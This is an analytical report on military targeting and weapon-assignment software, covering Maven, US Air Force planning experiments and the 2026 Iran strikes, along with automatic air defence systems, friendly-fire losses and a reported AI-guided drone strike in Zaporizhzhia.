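A missile from another theatre is usually in the air for many minutes, so its planners have time for an exact method, which takes a few seconds. Saving milliseconds matters more for local defence, or for changing a missile's target at the end of its flight.

These methods usually run on one computer that holds all the data, and two theatres may not have one. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction instead. Each unit calculates how much value its best available shot would remove, allowing for shots that others have already promised, and sends this figure to its neighbours as a bid. The units accept the best bids that do not conflict and repeat the process. In the example, a unit in A with a spare missile would bid 7 for an uncovered target in B but only 2.1 for a second shot at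 home. The units can keep the details of their weapons private, send few radio messages that an enemy could trace, and continue without a central computer. Auctions generally do not guarantee the best plan, and the evidence for this one comes from simulations.

### Keeping missiles for later

The standard formula assumes that all weapons are fired at once. In the dynamic version, commanders fire some weapons, check which targets have survived and then decide how to use the remaining weapons. Theatre A's commander could fire one missile at each target and hold two back. There is a 49 per cent chance that this destroys both targets, which leaves two missiles to lend to B or keep for the next attack. If one target survives, the commander fires both remaining missiles at it. If both targets survive, the commander fires one at each. The expected surviving value falls from 1.8 to about 0.9 with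 no extra missiles.

Hosein and Athans, in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, found a similar gain in a larger case. A hundred missiles attack ten equally valuable sites, ten at each, and one hit destroys a site. The defenders have 200 interceptors, each with a 0.6 chance of stopping a missile. If they must fire them all at once, the best plan gives 40 interceptors to each of five sites and none to the others, and they can expect 3.9 sites to survive. If they can hold half back for a second round, they can defend all ten sites and expect at least 7.1 to survive.

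Abandoning five sites saves more than spreading the interceptors evenly in a single salvo, which would save fewer than two. Since the sites are equally valuable, the formula gives the same score whichever five are abandoned. If each theatre had five sites, the program could therefore leave one theatre with no defence at all, and a minor detail of its code could decide which one.

A second round helps only if commanders can see what the first destroyed and the next missile can arrive before the target fires or moves. A weapon based in another theatre is more likely to arrive too late. How defenders should assign their shots also depends on their aim. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three aims: clearing an attack quickly, stopping every threat by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. It recommends one simple rule for the first two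 aims and a different rule for the third. It considers spreading shots evenly a sound choice when nobody knows which threats are hardest to hit. Its model gives defenders a fixed number of shots in each round and requires them to fire every one, so it cannot show how many missiles A should save for an attack next week.

### The cost of a wider war

In the single-salvo example, sending a missile from A to B removes 7 at B and gives up 2.1 at A, a net gain of 4.9. Suppose that firing from A might draw another country into the war, and that planners rate the harm of this wider war at 100 on the same scale. Each percentage point that a missile adds to the probability of the wider war then adds 1 to the expected harm. The best plan is to send both missiles if each adds less than 4.9 points, and neither if each adds more.

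Programmers could easily add a penalty for shots that cross into another theatre. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, already includes versions of the formula with a penalty for every weapon fired, as Mammadov and colleagues also do. Norkin also gives weapons and targets locations, which can affect the hit probabilities, but the formula has no penalty for firing across a border, which amounts to assuming that doing so has no political consequences.

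Setting the charge is much harder. If a government puts the harm from a wider war at 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls from 4.9 percentage points to 0.49. The best plan would then depend on whether the risk of war is 0.3 or 0.6 per cent, a difference that analysts probably could not detect reliably. The limit also depends on how the risk builds up. If the first missile from A carries all the risk and the second adds none, sending both is worthwhile up to a risk of 9.8 per cent. How a strike from one theatre might widen a war is a separate question, and may depend more on the opponent than on the number of missiles.

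The military figures are uncertain as well. Each transfer gains only 2.5 if every missile has a 0.5 chance of hitting, but 8.1 if the chance is 0.9. Hosein and Athans found that their results became very sensitive to this probability once it exceeded 0.5. A new enemy decoy could change the probability overnight. Target values are also matters of judgement. If A's commander set them and rated the targets in B below 3, the best plan would keep all four missiles in A.

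When a plan involves only two missiles, the commander can consider the politics after the software proposes it. In a plan with hundreds of linked assignments, rejecting one strike can change the best use of many other weapons, so the commander would need the software to recalculate. Governments could instead set firm limits in advance. They could forbid transfers without approval, or require at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target in A. The second rule would keep all four missiles at home, because one missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a target and two have a 91 per cent chance. Norkin's model allows such limits. They are blunt and may waste weapons, but they do not require anyone to estimate the probability of a war.

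Missile defence programs often give fixed weights to the distance, speed and importance of each threat. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autrenieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center call these weights "brittle and scenario-dependent". In their simulation, a language model receives the same information and assigns the interceptors without any stated weights. This may adapt better to new situations, but the model's assignments still give some considerations priority over others. Those priorities are much harder for a commander to find and challenge than a stated weight of 100 for a wider war.

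### What armed forces use

Public sources describe what several military programs do but give few details of how they work. The Japan Times (2023) reports that Israel's Fire Factory calculates the ammunition needed for targets the military has already approved, assigns thousands of these targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli official said people vet each target and raid plan. The report does not describe the program's mathematical method or how it sets priorities.

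Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), a project from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is a decision aid that adapts technology from online commerce. A commander who needs a sensor or weapon makes a request in a kind of marketplace, and units from other services can offer theirs. According to C4ISRNET (2020), the aim was to find a "good enough" option, which makes sense when finding the perfect one might take too long or depend on doubtful figures. DARPA (2020) reports that the Air Force used ACK among other tools in a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries.

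DARPA's *ACK* page notes that each domain, such as air or sea, has its own missions and authorities, which makes it difficult to compare the value of helping another domain with the harm of neglecting one's own work. The same difficulty applies between theatres, which also involve host governments and different opponents. ACK lets units offer an effect, such as destroying a radar, without revealing how they would achieve it. This protects secrets, but it could hide the weapon's launch site from the commander who requests the strike, and the political risk may depend on that site.

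Maven ranks the options for one target by time, distance and fuel. This is simpler than assigning weapons to all targets together, because the same ship could rank first for two targets when it has only one missile left. Public accounts do not explain whether Maven also resolves such conflicts across theatres, who sets the value of each target, or whether there is any penalty for using a weapon from another theatre.

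## What faster targeting has gained in exercises and in war

Software that finds targets and assigns weapons is worth having only if it changes the result of a fight. Its advocates claim several advantages, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

### What advocates hope to gain

Militaries have long hoped to hit fleeting targets, such as a missile launcher that will fire and drive away. In 2000 General John Jumper, who then led the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

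Striking many targets at once is different from targeting each one quickly. A headquarters must have a long list ready by a certain hour, but its staff may have spent weeks on each entry. If an air force destroys most of an enemy's radars in one night, the remaining crews have little time to cover the gaps.

Advocates also want to act before the enemy can respond. They often cite John Boyd, an American Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). The side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation while its opponent is still reacting to the previous one. This advantage depends on relative speed, so if both sides buy similar software, neither gains it and both have less time to think.

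Doing the same work with fewer staff is useful even if nobody fights any faster, because a smaller headquarters costs less and is easier to hide and move.

Massing effects from several regions means combining weapons from two or more theatres in one attack, which depends mainly on timing. If one missile needs 40 minutes to reach its target and another needs 10, the first must launch half an hour earlier for the missiles to arrive together. Software can quickly recalculate the schedule when a launch is late. There is less public evidence for this advantage than for the others, because American experiments across theatres mostly tested warnings, shared data and planning.

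### The human as the slowest part

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, presents the case for letting software decide without a person. Software can reduce the time for observing and orienting almost to zero, but it cannot make a person decide much faster, so a person who makes each decision limits the speed of the whole cycle. Human review is a safeguard, but it is also a disadvantage against an enemy that lets software decide, because that enemy could complete many cycles while its opponent completes one.

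The article applies this argument only to certain decisions, starting with cyber defence, for which it gives figures. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. This average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits a day for someone to approve a repair may be too late.

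The argument for removing human review is weaker for missiles than for cyber defence. Malicious code arrives almost instantly, so human review can account for most of a defender's delay. A missile from another theatre might fly for 40 minutes, so removing a two-minute approval would save less than 5 per cent of the time between proposing the strike and impact.

The Cipher Brief also argues that a reviewer who repeats all the software's work loses most of the time it saved, while one who repeats none of it adds little protection. But checking a plan can be much easier than writing one. An officer may notice within seconds that a proposed route crosses a neutral country, even if planning the route would have taken an hour. The article acknowledges that reviewers do catch errors in some kinds of work, but predicts that such errors will become rarer.

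Critics of the race for speed reply that better decisions may matter more than faster ones. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American analysts had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and a faster strike would have hit the same building.

Whether a faster but less accurate unit does better depends on how much harm a mistaken strike does. Suppose one unit strikes 20 targets an hour and 95 per cent are correct, while a faster unit strikes 100 and 90 per cent are correct. The slower unit makes one mistake an hour and the faster one makes ten. If a mistaken strike does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the slower unit has a net gain of 9 (19 minus 10) and the faster one a net loss of 10 (90 minus 100). The faster unit does better only if a mistaken strike does less than about eight times as much harm as a correct one does good.

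Speed and quality do not always conflict, because staff could spend the time they save on more checks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recommends AI for planning partly for this reason. It also warns that commanders who see how fast the software works may cut the time and staff for human judgement. The same program can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on how a headquarters uses the time saved.

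### How much a faster step saves

An official claimed speed gains for computer vision and language models in Maven that, multiplied together, would make targeting 50 times faster. This figure is unverified, and even if it is right for analysis, it does not apply to the whole strike.

Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes, of which 60 are analysis. Software that makes the analysis 50 times faster reduces it to 1.2 minutes. The other 40 minutes remain, so the strike takes 41.2 minutes and is about 2.4 times faster overall. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

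overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the step that is sped up (0.6 in the example), and s is how many times faster that step becomes (50). Even if analysis were instant, the other steps would still take 40 minutes, so the whole process would be only 2.5 times faster.

Whether the time saved matters depends on how long the target stays in place. If a launcher stays for an hour, the 41.2-minute strike hits it and the 100-minute strike misses. If it leaves after half an hour, both miss.

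Now suppose the remaining 40 minutes consist of 15 for the commander's decision and 25 for the missile's flight. Removing the decision would cut the total to 26.2 minutes, fast enough to hit the launcher that leaves after half an hour. This gain supports The Cipher Brief's argument. But a commander who had settled the legal and political questions beforehand might need only three minutes to decide. The strike would then take 29.2 minutes and still hit the launcher, with a person approving it.

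The calculation applies to one strike at a time. A headquarters can also approve more strikes per hour by having several officers work in parallel, without any of them deciding faster.

Air operations have a much larger bottleneck. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that American planners normally need 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day's flights. They must match each target with a weapon, an aircraft and a crew, then arrange tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day begins. Commanders keep a few aircraft ready for urgent targets, but too few to handle dozens of changes.

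During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks repeatedly wanted to move a couple of dozen targets up the list but had to wait three or four days. Finding the targets faster would not have helped, because his staff already knew where they were. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom saw Franks's frustration, think AI could speed up steps that now take 60 hours of the 72-hour process, but the complete system they propose does not yet exist.

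### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence that targeting can be done with fewer staff comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that sends forces abroad at short notice. It helped develop Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find targets, check that they are lawful, rank them and assign them to firing units. The exercises move from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The first test with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but developers and soldiers then revised the system in 90-day cycles.

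*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. More than 2,000 staff supported that cell, which is reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. *Beyond Targeting* dates the result to 2022, but CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

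This is good evidence that Maven removed a great deal of manual work, but weaker evidence of a hundredfold gain from AI. Probasco does not say how the two cells' performance was measured, and the system's details are secret. The 2003 cell faced a real enemy, while the corps fired at practice targets. Much of the gain may come from shared maps, better networks and easier access to satellite images, which would help even without AI. The 20 people also depend on many others, since at least 21 companies contributed software or AI.

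Soldiers also told Probasco's team that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They consulted the developers, who quickly improved it. A unit cut off from the developers in a war might have to use the weaker version.

Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided this work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Matching the 2003 cell does not show that they could make good decisions at that pace.

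### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and military crews try them in simulated battles. The Air Force's public affairs staff wrote the official accounts, so independent reporting is a useful check on them.

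In April 2025 the first experiment tested software that suggests what a crew could do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. Crews completed one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh of the unaided time, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people did, with a similar error rate. Because the aided round came second, practice may explain part of the improvement. The organisers could have tested this by having half the crews use the software first.

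The second experiment, in July 2025, dealt with matching weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in 16 minutes. The software was about 400 times faster per plan. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 per problem, far more than a commander could compare during a battle.

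Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude describes a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Spotting that error requires knowing both the weapon and the weather. Henley says the software was as accurate as people, but also reports that only 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid. The organisers believed a single change would have raised this above 90 per cent.

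At 70 per cent, three of every ten plans would be unusable. Checking all ten would take longer than people needed to write three plans themselves if a crew spent more than about 95 seconds on each. Crews could save time by checking only the two or three most promising plans, if the software ranks them well.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most favourable result. Software from six companies and an in-house team proposed plans for problems such as protecting a drifting ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the human plans.

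The experiment's conditions favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews had to learn roughly 20 pages of new material, and many forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the same material beforehand so its software could read it. A fairer comparison would have given the crews time to prepare and used the real, classified data they know.

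The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, so it doesn't show how well an average one performed. The simulation did not fully include weather, which the software had failed to allow for in Claude's example from the second experiment. Instead, organisers announced events such as airfield closures by hand. No tool was ready for real operations, and proposing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an order. Still, the result supports using such software to help people who face too much unfamiliar information. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of its plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

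A follow-up in May 2026 linked three kinds of tool, so that one program's suggestions became the next program's input. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 to 60 minutes for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. He was comparing the first week with the second, so practice and software changes could both have contributed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that data analysis was still under way when the director spoke to reporters. Neither article gives an error rate.

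Errors matter more when programs are linked. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and if their mistakes are independent and no later step corrects them, the final plan is right only about 73 per cent of the time. Checking one tool's output before the next tool uses it could catch some of these mistakes, but would use up some of the time saved.

### The strikes on Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign or explain the comparison. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity.

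It is hard to tell how much of this pace was due to AI. If planners followed the normal 72-hour cycle, they had chosen most of the opening day's targets for aircraft before the war began. Software may have saved staff time by helping them compile and update the list. But the first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready, and it does not show how quickly anyone could find and strike a new target.

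Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Vision of Humanity treats his statement as apparently confirming that the Army has reached its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, but Cooper gave no such figure. A thousand strikes in a day is about 42 an hour, although staff must also have considered targets they rejected.

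The pace fell after the opening day. By 9 April the war had lasted at least four weeks, so the later average was at most about 430 targets a day. Planners may have prepared a long list of targets for the opening attack, but the number of useful targets or available weapons may also have fallen. To separate AI's contribution from advance planning, Central Command would have to publish how many targets its staff first found during the war and how long each took to strike.

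The total also includes strikes that were mistaken or achieved little. The Human Rights Activists News Agency recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. Some of them occurred in a strike on a school in Minab, which a preliminary investigation attributed to outdated intelligence.

### What speed did not settle

Faster targeting uses up munitions sooner. An artillery unit with 600 rockets would run out in 60 hours if it fired ten an hour, and in 25 hours if it fired 2.4 times as fast. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that Maven could leave Army units short of ammunition unless resupply also speeds up. Units' supply reports are often incomplete or wrong, and planners still coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat. Better software could find the nearest rockets and plan the trucks' route, but only factories can replace the rockets once stocks run out.

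Damage assessment can reduce the waste. If 300 of 1,000 targets survive a first attack, staff who know which ones survived can fire 300 missiles in the second attack instead of another 1,000. Maven already helps with this work, and language models may help staff read mission reports faster. But a satellite picture of a hole in a roof may not show whether the equipment in the basement still works, no matter how fast a program analyzes the picture.

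The enemy also adapts. Russian jamming reduced the usefulness of Ukrainian drones that relied on satellite navigation and radio control, so Ukraine developed drones that compare camera images with the terrain below. Vision of Humanity reports that the newest ones need neither a satellite signal nor a radio operator. A country under air attack can likewise move its launchers more often, build decoys and stop using radios. The targets that survive the first days are likely to be those that are hardest for software to recognise, so early results may overstate how well the software will work later.

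The number of targets struck also doesn't show whether a war has achieved its political aims. The targeting cell whose work the XVIII Airborne Corps matched with 20 people had served in the invasion of Iraq. Baghdad fell within three weeks, but American troops then fought an insurgency for years and never found the weapons of mass destruction that their government had given as its main reason for invading.

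## Weapons that already fire without waiting for a person

Crews under missile attack do not have time to wait and check again, so navies and air defence units automated firing decades before anyone discussed doing so across theatres.

### Ninety seconds or thirty

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar for most of its flight. The radar first detects it at a distance that depends on the height of both:

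distance in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 19 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 90 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second takes 30. If the ship needs 10 seconds to classify the object and its interceptor flies for 15, the crew has 65 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 5 seconds for the faster one.

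Even these figures overstate the time available, because they are based on a single shot and an interception right beside the ship. To leave time for a second interceptor with the same flight time, the crew would have at most 50 seconds to decide about the slower missile and none for the faster one. If four of the slower missiles arrived together, an officer who considered them one by one would have about 16 seconds for each.

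A higher radar gives the crew more time. They would have 65 seconds for the faster missile too if they knew about it when it was 81 kilometres away, which would take a radar about 300 metres up. An aircraft can carry one and send its data to the ship. Links between units can therefore give people more time to decide if the links work and the data are right, though they can also reduce that time.

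### How Aegis, Patriot and close-in guns work

An air defence system has to classify an object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identify it as friendly, hostile or neutral. Radar helps mainly with classification, since missiles and airliners differ in speed, height and path. For identification, armed forces rely heavily on a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off.

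Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers and on some allied ships. Its flat radar panels steer their beams electronically, so it can search the sky and follow many objects at once. The computer gives each object a track number, measures its speed, course and height, and adds any reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. It then compares the track with rules that the crew entered beforehand. One rule might cover anything that approaches from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height, without a friendly reply. If a track matches a rule, the computer works out when to launch an interceptor, which the ship guides towards the target. The radar then shows whether the target is still flying.

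Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who watched an Aegis crew train, describes the system's four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people direct each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares more of the engagement, but an operator decides whether to fire. A third mode automates most of the remaining steps but still requires a person to act before launch. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches the rules unless someone stops it. A separate key switch blocks every launch until a crew member turns it.

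The land-based Patriot system uses one main radar to find targets and help guide its interceptors. Software in a control vehicle classifies each track, estimates where a ballistic missile would land and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery fires at the moment the software calculates, unless the operator cancels the engagement. Crews have generally reserved automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion and resemble few friendly objects.

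Close-in guns are a ship's last defence. The American Phalanx combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a gun that fires about 75 rounds a second. It tracks both the target and its own bullets, and corrects its aim until they meet. In manual mode, the gun tracks a threat but fires only when a sailor presses a button. In automatic mode, it searches for threats, selects a target and fires by itself, although the crew can make it hold fire.

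Phalanx has an effective range of roughly 1.5 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in 5 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second in 1.7. A sailor could hardly recognise a mistake and stop the gun in that time. The meaningful human decision therefore comes earlier, when an officer switches on the automatic mode, sets its limits and checks what else is flying nearby.

### Shooting at the wrong aircraft

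On 3 July 1988, the American Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, reconstructed the event from the ship's recordings, which showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code. One operator had reported a military code, probably because he had left his IFF equipment set to the range of the airfield and picked up another aircraft there. Others had reported that the airliner was descending. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread correct data, and that Aegis had performed as designed.

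The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. He authorised the launch himself, so the weapon did not fire automatically, but the equipment made the mistake easier. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude on a smaller display and compare it with an earlier reading from memory. The inquiry recommended looking at ways to show this information on the large screens.

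A data link between ships may also have contributed. The *Vincennes* and another ship had given the airliner different track numbers. After the network merged the two tracks, the *Vincennes*'s original number passed to a distant aircraft that was descending. Later analysts have suggested that someone who asked about the old number was given the wrong aircraft's altitude. Crew error and failed identification are well established, while the link's role is plausible but less certain.

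A clearer failure of an automatic mode came in the 1991 Gulf War. The battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of reflective material that confuse radar, and the Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate *Jarrett* fired at it. A few rounds hit the *Missouri*. According to a Pentagon account, the gun was in automatic mode. It could not recognize that a friendly ship lay behind its target, and the crew had no time to intervene.

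#### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they thought was self-defence and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

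The British inquiry found several causes. The software's rules for recognising such missiles were so broad that a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider air picture, and its crew had been trained more to recognise threats than to spot false alarms. Fixing any one of these problems might have saved the aircraft.

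Automatic fire contributed more directly to the second loss. On 2 April, Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, a headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" while its control system was in automatic mode, so the battery launched without a separate order to fire. The interceptors hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Sensor and software faults produced the false track, but the people involved also failed to see that readying the launchers in automatic mode would cause them to fire.

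The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, the weak links between air defence units and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and even a very small error rate could kill someone. The same batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so turning them off would have left those areas exposed.

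#### From the Red Sea to Kuwait

Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, shooting down one jet and narrowly missing another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and attributed it to rushed training, failed equipment and repeated miscommunication, problems that had built up long before the shooting.

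The losses over Kuwait show how quickly people can blame automation before they know what happened. Three American F-15E fighters went down there on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, and all six crew ejected safely. The official American statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean either missile batteries or fighters. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said it was generally accepted that a Patriot missile was responsible, and linked the incident to the dispute over AI weapons.

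The better-sourced reports suggest that a pilot shot down the F-15s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer thought ground fire was the most likely explanation. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ could not confirm a similar Wall Street Journal report but noted that damage to one aircraft was consistent with an attack from the air.

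If this is right, a person chose to fire, and the unexplained failure was in identifying the aircraft. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, but nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on. Kuwaiti forces were also under strain, as Iranian drones had reportedly just entered their airspace and a drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data list all three jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms that it was friendly fire but not why it happened. The cause could be a broken transponder, a hasty pilot or a missing link between the two air forces, and there is no good evidence that an automatic weapon fired.

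Holding fire can also be deadly. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, use the case to argue that detecting a threat is of little use if defenders cannot identify it.

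### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

Attack weapons that choose their own targets also predate current AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without contact with an operator. Some analysts think they did, but the manufacturer disputes this.

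On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone was using AI to choose its final target. Ukrainian officials and experts told the newspaper that operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where its software was meant to pick out an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank.

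Nobody seriously disputes the explosion or the deaths, and some of the hardware evidence is firm. Reporters photographed a small computer inside each of two other wrecked drones of the same kind. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but cannot trace resales.

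The evidence that this drone chose its own target comes from Ukrainian investigators. They told the paper that it flew in a group of about six drones that sent no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for an operator. They also said they had read unencrypted files from the module, which contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The files are the most important evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone could also follow a fixed route to fixed coordinates.

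No outside body has publicly checked the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, but according to Rzeczpospolita, she said this was true only if the findings were right. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also qualifies the claim, attributing it to what experts believe. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) drops the condition and presents the strike as the first reported use of "killer robots" against civilians. The evidence makes autonomy likely but doesn't yet justify dropping the condition.

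Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, the software did not target the three people. The drone failed to get past a building next to the station and blew up there. A drone on a fixed route could have hit the same wall. A human pilot might have steered around it or broken off the attack, so removing the operator may have led to their deaths. But a pilot might also have hit the station and killed others.

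The American definitions also leave some doubt about whether the drone was autonomous. If the operator selected one station and the drone could attack only the tanks there, someone could argue that the tanks were a "specific target group" and the drone was semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was clearly autonomous.

A petrol station doesn't move, so attacking one doesn't require the fast response that justifies automatic defence. Autonomy appeals to attackers because a drone that doesn't use a radio link can't lose it to jamming. Russia and Ukraine have both widely used software that keeps a drone on a target after an operator has chosen it. Ukrainian officials say that since May Russia has also been testing drones around Zaporizhzhia that choose targets without an operator. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied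 Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

### Golden Dome

The largest proposed extension of automatic defence is Golden Dome, a shield meant to protect the United States from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. A Patriot battery defends a small area, mostly with its own radar and launchers, whereas Golden Dome would combine satellites that track missiles worldwide with interceptors on land and in orbit. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force preparing to operate the shield, described connecting equipment across the country so that crews can use "any sensor, best shooter".

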